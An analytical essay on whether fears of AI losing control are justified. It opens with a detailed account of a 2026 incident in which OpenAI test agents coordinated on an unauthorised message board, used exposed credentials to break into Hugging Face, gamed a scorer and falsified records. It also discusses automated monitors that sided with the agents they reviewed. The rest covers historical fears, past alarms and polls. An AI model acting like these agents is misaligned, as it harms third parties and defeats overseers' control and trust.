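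As part of this search, they turned to Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the message board. The next day the same agent found a first way into the company's systems. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in. The total reached about 700, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

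According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. They gained administrator-level access across several parts of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours after their first command on one of these processes.

The attack faded after a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended them, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, when OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked anyone.

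### What drove the agents

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators could read it. When the investigators report that agents "believed" or "wanted" something, they are relying on what the agents wrote and then did.

Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, reported that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. According to them, the agents joined anyway because they expected it to help the shared effort to cheat, and because they had a general tendency to help other agents. This is hard to reconcile with what Fortune (2026) said a few weeks earlier, in late July, that the AI had not known it was hacking. Fortune also said that the AI was only completing a task. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write the company's own account, supports that claim, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

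OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators' explanation fits the sequence of events better, since the agents could already produce the flags and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Under either explanation, this was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

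OpenAI traced this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools did not allow. It took control of the machine it was working on to change the time, and was rewarded again. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that such unauthorised probing had become more common during one of the research model's training runs.

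The July tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own trials. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among these 198. Agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work.

This is the same problem as the assistant that learns to flatter customers, but with much higher stakes. It also supports part of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. The agents had the narrow aim of passing a test, and they acquired credentials, computers and helpers because these seemed useful for that aim.

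This evidence gives less support to Omohundro's other prediction, that such a system would resist being switched off. Several agents crashed their own runs in experiments for the group. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent decided to wait for the service to recover, and another told the board that its credential no longer worked. However, these agents were losing a tool, and nobody was threatening to shut them down before they could finish. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants a full inquiry to answer that question, among others, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

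### How OpenAI found out

The first signs had appeared two months earlier. On 8 May an agent that could not complete its task tried to break through the same internal service to reach the internet. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service, and a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting online without permission.

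On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, in which agents were using the service as a message board, and the responders on duty advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. The next day responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it and shut it down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

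OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. By the next day, the agents had started a new message board.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to other agents that had broken into its internal systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI understood what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

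OpenAI then quickly stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and began to rebuild the affected systems. By 23 July its staff had reported that nothing was still running on that family of research models, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down.

OpenAI therefore seems to have had effective control for most of this time, but did not use it because it had not understood what it was seeing. The responders who let the test continue on 27 June were probably not worried about losing control of it, and their confidence contributed to the problem.

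Such behavior may become harder to notice as companies also use AI to monitor it. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person, as Mint reports. That may be enough human review, but only if the automated reviewers select the right transcripts.

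The investigation of the attack gives some reason to doubt that they would. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

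In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases the investigators found were small trials, intended to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators found no large-scale falsification but could not rule it out, since a successful attempt would be hard to detect.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigators examined, which left out the events in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself. It could remove confidential details from their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

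### Human failure or machine failure

Some readers of the two reports blame people more than machines. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. This view has much to support it, since OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, switched off safeguards, connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service, and restarted the tests without understanding what had gone wrong.

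The best evidence for LeCun's view is an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. The company measured how often a model broke into off-limits systems during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in OpenAI's commercial products cut the rate by a factor of more than a hundred in some cases. If ordinary precautions nearly remove a problem, it looks like the kind that LeCun expects engineers to solve by gradual refinement.

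But these results are preliminary, they come from OpenAI, and a small rate can still matter when there are tens of thousands of agents. If participation in the attack had also fallen a hundredfold, about seven agents would have taken part instead of 700. Seven might never have found one another, but a single agent found both the first working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face.

Human error is also only a partial explanation. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, and their instructions ruled out the kind of shortcut they were looking for. They used previously unknown flaws, and they were back on the internet one day after OpenAI resumed the tests. Poor security explains why they succeeded, but not why hundreds of them tried. To explain the attempts, OpenAI's own report points to training that rewarded similar behaviour. It calls the agents' actions misaligned,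 meaning that they went against what the developers intended.

It would not be very reassuring if people were to blame, because people will also set up, supervise and repair the next systems. In this case, a leading AI company had about two months of warnings. Human error weakens the version of the fear in which a machine turns against its makers, but strengthens the more mundane version in which an organisation fails to notice what its machines are doing.

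### From a local loss of control to a permanent one

The July incident was a local loss of control, and people reversed it. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt its systems and locked down the research model. The agents depended on computing power that OpenAI could withdraw. The incident did not require a superintelligence, since the research model was about the same size as one OpenAI already sold.

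It was probably not an isolated event. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have done so in other incidents. The agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July used a different research model, along with material the earlier agents had left behind. In September OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to Reuters.

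These cases show that AI systems sometimes act outside their authority and that their developers may take weeks to notice, but they can't show that a permanent loss of control is likely. A permanent loss of control would require agents to keep running after people discovered them, either on machines that nobody could reach or in a role so important that nobody dared to interrupt it. The agents would also have to withstand everything that companies and governments did to stop them. None of the July agents came close to doing this. But past success in regaining control is weak evidence about much more capable systems, which might hide better or be harder to remove.

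One of the investigators, writing a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get. "A major warning shot" is a fair description, but whether it is the last depends on how quickly AI improves and how well companies learn from their mistakes. The attack is little help in predicting either.

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in one type of training fell by a further 59 per cent. But OpenAI reported that researchers shifted computing power to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. The company had shown that it could hold back one model,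 but the total amount of this training hardly changed.

The attack matters to the risk explanation because it gave the public a real sign of danger to respond to. But people feared runaway machines long before July 2026, and this evidence cannot explain that earlier fear.

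## What earlier fears of machines and technologies show

People imagined artificial servants long before anyone could build one, and the earliest stories were mostly hopeful. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces the idea to the *Iliad*, in which Hephaestus, the disabled god of metalworking, makes golden handmaidens to help him in his forge. Even Talos, a bronze giant who threw boulders at invaders, did so to protect Crete. Suspicion came later, in medieval western Europe, which lost the craft of making automata for centuries and associated it with the Byzantine and Arab worlds. Scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured to own a bronze head that could answer any question, and in these stories the head is destroyed.

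The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life. In the version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, it obeys to the end, though Berent describes the golem as a rebel. It has the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead and grows bigger every day. Its owner can stop it by rubbing out the first letter, which leaves the word for "dead". One man waits too long to do this, and his golem grows until he can no longer reach its forehead. He orders it to pull off his boots, rubs out the letter when it bends down, and dies under the falling clay.

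In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature turns on Victor Frankenstein after Victor abandons it, then demands a mate. Victor begins to make one but tears her apart because he fears the pair would have children and "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth". The novel already contains the worry that artificial beings could multiply beyond their maker's control and endanger humanity.

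Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. His robots are artificial workers made of flesh rather than metal, and they kill every human except one. Near the end, a manager of the company that made them says that demand, not management, determined how many robots it produced.

None of these writers had seen a machine that could think, so people can evidently fear one before it exists. The fear may still be justified once somebody builds one. The Greeks, for example, imagined a fatal flight in the story of Icarus more than two thousand years before the first fatal aeroplane crash.

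### Warnings that came with reasons

In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Writing as "Cellarius", Butler applied the theory of evolution to steam engines and watches. He argued that people act as natural selection for machines by keeping the ones that serve them best. People also keep adding devices that let machines regulate themselves, and he thought this ability would one day be to machines what intellect is to people. He predicted that humans would become the machines' domestic animals, but that the machines would treat them kindly because they would need people to repair them and build new ones.

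The letter then calls for people to destroy every machine at once, and adds that if they can't, this proves that their servitude has begun. It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this, since he also promises his readers a comfortable life as pets. According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Butler reused the piece in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Darwin was offended. Butler's claim about servitude is weak, because people cannot do without wheat either, and it does not rule them. But the gradual dependence he described requires no rebellion or sudden leap in intelligence, and it is still one of the more plausible ways for people to lose control.

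In the BBC radio lecture *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by switching off the power at the right moments, he said, they would "feel greatly humbled". He thought this danger would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it came at all, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

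In the same lecture, he remarked that many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea". He was describing people who deny that machines could think. The remark resembles the control explanation, except that their dislike made them disbelieve in the danger rather than fear it. Wounded pride or a wish to stay in charge can therefore lead people to underestimate a danger as well as exaggerate it.

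Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presents Turing as a satirist of such fears. He had plenty to satirise, since the press had found an early model of his computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". But the article reports that he called the prospect "remote" and omits the rest of the sentence, where he said that it "can give us anxiety". It also mixes in remarks from another of his radio talks, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he said that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, as in *Erewhon*. He may have been joking about *Erewhon*, but that is less clear than the article suggests.

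The article also accepted Turing's 1952 estimate that it would be at least 100 years before a computer passed his test of holding a conversation like a person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing probably had a harder test in mind, but this result weakens the article's reassurance that such machines were a long way off.

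Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described an existing draughts program in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The program learned from its games and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener argued that a machine can escape people's effective control by acting faster than they can understand what it is doing, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. In his example, a computer runs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the owner is bankrupt by the time he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

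Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. The power to stop a machine is useless to people who don't know that they should. The comparison fits OpenAI's position in July 2026 well. Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a slave who is both intelligent and obedient. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

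Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, replied in the same journal a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. This is a reasonable objection to *Frankenstein*, but it does not answer the bottle factory example, because the owner himself asked for as many bottles as possible.

### Dominance and uprising

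In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear people will then no longer need one another. They hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will turn against them.

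The paper calls this last pair dominance and uprising, and treats control as the link between each hope and its fear. An army of robots is attractive to the general who commands it and terrifying once it stops obeying orders. In a lecture, Dihal makes the same point that Wiener made about the slave. She traces the problem to the hopes themselves, because the human-like qualities a machine would need to fulfil them would also allow it to refuse.

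The same wish for control seems to make Kurzweil hopeful and others afraid, which is a problem for the control explanation. The pairing of hope and fear suggests that people may hope when they expect to control the machines and fear when they don't. But the risk explanation predicts the same pairing, since any powerful tool is useful under control and dangerous out of it. Stories are also a biased sample of what people think, because a novel in which the robots always obey would not sell many copies.

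If people in different countries face the same machines but fear them to different degrees, something other than the machines must affect the fear. Commentators often contrast western fears with attitudes in Japan, where the friendly android Astro Boy has been a popular hero since the 1950s. The anthropologist Beth Singler says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that young white men write most stories about AI, for readers like themselves.

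There is little evidence for this contrast. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their attitudes to robots and found that the Japanese were not particularly positive. Americans were the least negative and Mexicans the most. The sample was not representative, and the questions were about ordinary robots, not superintelligence. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a nation's attitudes from its comic books.

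### The fear as myth or projection

Several writers have looked for the source of the fear in the people who have it. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) that books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In this pattern, the present world is flawed, a great transformation is coming, and the saved will live in a perfect new world with new bodies. Geraci was mainly explaining the hopes of enthusiasts, but *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends the comparison to people who expect disaster. In this version, a prophecy leads to suffering and then to a crisis in which humanity may perish, until a higher power steps in and paradise follows.

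The resemblance is real and may help explain why the story spreads, but the pattern is loose enough to fit true warnings too. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Nobody could tell from the shape of the story whether a particular asteroid was on course to hit. Wiener's bottle factory example also lacks the pattern's final paradise, since it ends with the owner bankrupt.

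Berent offers a psychological explanation instead. People intuitively divide the world into objects, which move only when something pushes them, and agents, which have minds and move by themselves. A thinking machine is both, and Berent argues that people find this so disturbing that they imagine the machine has an immaterial mind, then mistake their own unease for a threat from it. The account is plausible for golems and zombies, but it doesn't easily explain why fear of machines varies over time. If the intuition is part of human nature, the Greeks had it too, yet Cave and Dihal found that the Greeks mostly imagined such machines as perfect servants. Berent also gives the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as an example of the disturbing mixture, but people seem happy to live with Roombas.

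She dismissed an AI takeover for a separate reason, that the machines of 2020 were too stupid. Apple's assistant Siri listed local McDonald's branches when asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's. That was the right kind of evidence, but it is now out of date.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He found it telling that few prophets of disaster imagine an AI that solves problems without any desire to dominate. LeCun's argument is similar, and the same reply applies, because the chess robot and the coffee robot cause trouble without wanting to dominate anyone. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that such examples require people brilliant enough to build a superintelligence but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. That combination is easier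 to imagine after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company while OpenAI was testing them.

There is some evidence that projection affects scholarly work as well as films. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many treat machines as rivals with human-like minds. A considerable share link the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, and one predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. These papers deserve Pinker's criticism, but the review left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place.

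The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they behaved that way themselves. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the apparently harmless task of picking strawberries, redesigns itself and becomes a danger to civilisation. To Chiang, this sounds like a company that pursues growth at any cost. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his conclusion that the billionaires have made "a devil in their own image".

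In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander replied with a parody arguing that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, so stars are the real fusion power plants, and therefore nobody will ever build one on Earth. The parody works because two things can be alike and both exist. If anything, Chiang's comparison makes the danger more plausible. If companies already harm people by pursuing a narrow goal too well, it is at least possible for something people made to serve them to do this.

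The two worries also reinforce each other. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism and the x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the connection with capitalism and argues that profit would make a dangerous AI harder to switch off. Čapek's factory manager also used profit as an excuse for not stopping. An AI that could endanger everyone would probably be worth more than any other asset, and it might be harder to shut down than the New York Stock Exchange.

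Chiang has since restated his view more broadly. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him as saying that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. The New Yorker article separately argues against the assumptions behind the intelligence explosion. If that argument succeeds, it could show that the danger is small, which his diagnosis of billionaires cannot do. The diagnosis also doesn't fit very well with the idea that the fear reflects a wish to feel in control. Musk has more influence over technology than almost anyone alive, so if a feeling of powerlessness drives his fear, it is not the ordinary kind.

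### What such a reading can prove

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much a successful diagnosis of this kind would achieve. Suppose that 1,000 new technologies could frighten people and that 100 of them are dangerous. Before anyone looks at public opinion, a given technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous.

If 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and people come to fear half of the dangerous ones and half of the harmless ones, they fear 50 dangerous technologies and 450 harmless ones. Ten per cent of the technologies they fear are dangerous, the same share as among all 1,000, so their fear is no evidence either way. If they instead come to fear 70 per cent of the dangerous ones and 50 per cent of the harmless ones, their fear is weak evidence of danger.

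| Public reaction | Dangerous technologies | Harmless technologies | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Fear, equally common in both groups | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Fear, in 70% of dangerous and 50% of harmless cases | 70 | 450 | about 13.5% |
| Calm, in the other 30% and 50% | 30 | 450 | about 6% |

Berent, Pinker and Chiang all give reasons to think that people would fear thinking machines whether or not the machines were dangerous. If they are completely right, the chance of danger falls from 13.5 per cent back to 10, but no lower. To get below 10 per cent, a critic needs evidence about the machines, or has to show that people are less likely to fear a technology when it is dangerous than when it is safe.

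A person's initial estimate of the risk affects their final estimate far more than learning that other people are afraid, and the diagnosis of that fear gives no information about what the initial estimate should be. Someone who begins at 1 per cent ends at about 1.4 after learning that people are afraid, and someone who begins at 50 ends at about 58. They can't repeat this update for each frightened person. If a thousand people got their fear from the same *Terminator* film, their fear counts as roughly one piece of evidence.

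### Three past alarms

Another common argument for calm is that people have panicked about technology before and been wrong. People often cite three such alarms, and in each case those in charge acted on the danger or at least investigated it.

One earlier fear concerned recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1974 he and ten other scientists called for a pause in the riskiest work. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of it under precautions matched to the estimated risk. For some experiments, scientists had to use weakened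 bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

In the late 1970s a team at the US National Institutes of Health tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus, and the government relaxed its rules. Nobody has since traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA.

The year 2000 problem arose from an undisputed fault in software. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might read "00" as 1900. People feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail at midnight. By common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing the code. Little went wrong that night, but some faults did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them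 the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less on preparing for the Y2K bug and also had few serious failures. This is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, but it doesn't prove that most of it was, because these countries relied less on computers or benefited from software that others had already repaired.

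Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. In 2008, two of these people sued in a US court to stop the collider. Physicists at CERN, which runs it, answered that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with even more energy for billions of years. But a black hole from a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one from the collider might be slow enough to stay inside it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The collider started high-energy collisions in 2010, and they have not harmed the Earth.

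### Why a clean record is weak evidence

The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence that an alarm was false if people took precautions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being right and that precautions prevent nine out of ten of the disasters that would otherwise follow. If people take precautions and no disaster happens, the chance that the alarm was right falls only to about 47 per cent. If nobody had taken precautions, and the danger would certainly have shown itself by then, the chance would fall to zero.

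The year 2000 problem is the clearest case of this. For recombinant DNA, the experiment with mice is much better evidence of safety than the decades without an epidemic, because precautions were in place for many of those years. The collider's record counts for more, because its operators took no special precautions against black holes. But when a danger would kill everyone, anyone able to look back will find a clean record, whether they were safe or lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much such a record is worth. The evidence from white dwarfs avoids this problem, because astronomers would have survived to notice if the stars were missing.

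This second weakness applies only to dangers that leave no witnesses. A power grid failure leaves many, and a permanent loss of control over AI might too, if people survived it.

The list of past alarms is also selective, because it leaves out warnings that proved right. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for a report by the European Environment Agency (2013), and found only four that were clearly false. In most of the others, the risk was real or still in dispute, or the authorities had never acted on the alarm. The agency favours precaution and such judgements are debatable, but even if the count were much higher, many of the 88 would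 still not be proven false alarms.

AI resembles the collider least, because there is no natural superintelligence to study. Engineers also cannot search a model for a bad goal the way programmers searched code for two-digit years. The closest parallel is recombinant DNA, where researchers tested a weaker version of the danger under containment and relaxed the rules when it proved harmless. OpenAI's July test was also meant to be contained, but the agents got out.

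## What surveys find

Between mid-September and late October 2026, at least six polling teams asked Americans about the dangers of AI. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two to three months earlier, and the heads of several AI companies had just called for slower development. Most respondents said they were worried. The number of them who fear a loss of control is less clear, because few pollsters asked about that directly and modest changes in wording shifted the answers by tens of percentage points.

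### How many people are afraid

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73 per cent of Americans were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

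In the same poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming it. Many of the 52 per cent presumably fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI for harm.

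The popular story of the singularity, in which nobody commands the machine, is not what worries Americans most. This fits poorly with the version of the control explanation in which people express their distrust of a few powerful companies as a fear of disobedient machines. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent of people said openly that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so they did not need to express that distrust as a fear of machines.

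A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, came closer to the question of control. They polled Americans from 24 to 28 September (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About as many wanted the government to protect the workforce. The answer about control shows a priority rather than a fear, since someone who thinks AI is safely under control today can still want it to stay there.

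Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota quoted in that article, shows how hard it is to sort people into the two explanations. He worries most about a specific threat to his living, that self-driving trucks will take his job. But he also brought up *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," which is probably true.

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September and asked how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

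In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, while 62 per cent saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Most Americans seem to find this kind of loss of control, which is close to the gradual dependence Samuel Butler described in 1863, easier to believe in than extinction.

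The most direct survey question comes from Russia. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the polling company Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults whether fears that the further development of AI could escape human control were "rather well-founded or rather exaggerated". Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 per cent called the fears definitely well-founded and 41 per cent rather well-founded. Thirty-one per cent thought them exaggerated, and 10 per cent could not say. Respondents who called the fears well-founded were not necessarily worried themselves.

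In Russia, people over 60 were the most likely to take the danger seriously, at 68 per cent, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the United States, young people are more pessimistic. ABC News found that 65 per cent of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. AI is much the same in both countries, so the difference could come from people's circumstances, but it could also come from the questions. The Russians were asked about control and the Americans about AI in general, which a 25-year-old may take as mostly a question about finding work.

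### How wording changes the answer

In the summer of 2023, 76 per cent of American voters told pollsters that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The same year, the research organisation Rethink Priorities gave Americans a short list of possible causes of human extinction and asked which was the most likely. About 4 per cent chose AI, and far more chose nuclear war.

These results are consistent. Agreeing that something could happen one day is easy, and people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, whereas choosing AI from a list means ranking it above nuclear war. The 2026 polls show the same pattern, in that more people are concerned about such an outcome than expect it, and fewer still consider it a priority.

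YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, in a question that did not name AI. Because AI is a technology, this figure should logically be at least as high as the one for AI, but it is much lower than Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the verbs, since YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end the human race and Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could* threaten it. The rest is probably because the word "AI" brings a particular story to mind.

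In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) found that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
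| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov | 41% |
| The risk that AI destroys humanity is significant or almost certain | Politico, September 2026 | 37% |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | ABC News, October 2026 | 33% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
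| AI is one of their two most important issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% |
| AI is the likeliest cause of extinction on a list | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 4% |

A newspaper can therefore cite a respectable poll to report either that three-quarters of Americans fear for the survival of humanity or that hardly any of them care. The results at the top and middle of the table are easy to reconcile. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone has good reason to be very concerned, and should also answer that extinction is unlikely.

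Although 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6 per cent ranked it among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue. That leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did rank AI, or roughly 7 per cent of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about 5 per cent ranked it. Voters who expect extinction are therefore barely more likely than others to put AI among their top two issues.

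Many of those who gave that answer may not firmly believe it, since giving it has no consequences for them. This would fit the control explanation, or at least a fear that isn't based on much thought about evidence. But "don't care", the phrase in Jain's title, goes too far. Respondents could pick only two issues, and some may have left AI out because they think voting can't do anything about it. A poll of this kind can't distinguish them from people who are indifferent. About four in ten Americans trust neither party to handle AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

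When pollsters ask people to compare AI's possible harms, people usually worry less about loss of control than about something more familiar. In the October list, extinction came below hacking (73 per cent), job losses (65 per cent) and economic inequality (54 per cent). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters lean towards economic disruption when asked to choose whether that or AI falling out of human control worries them more.

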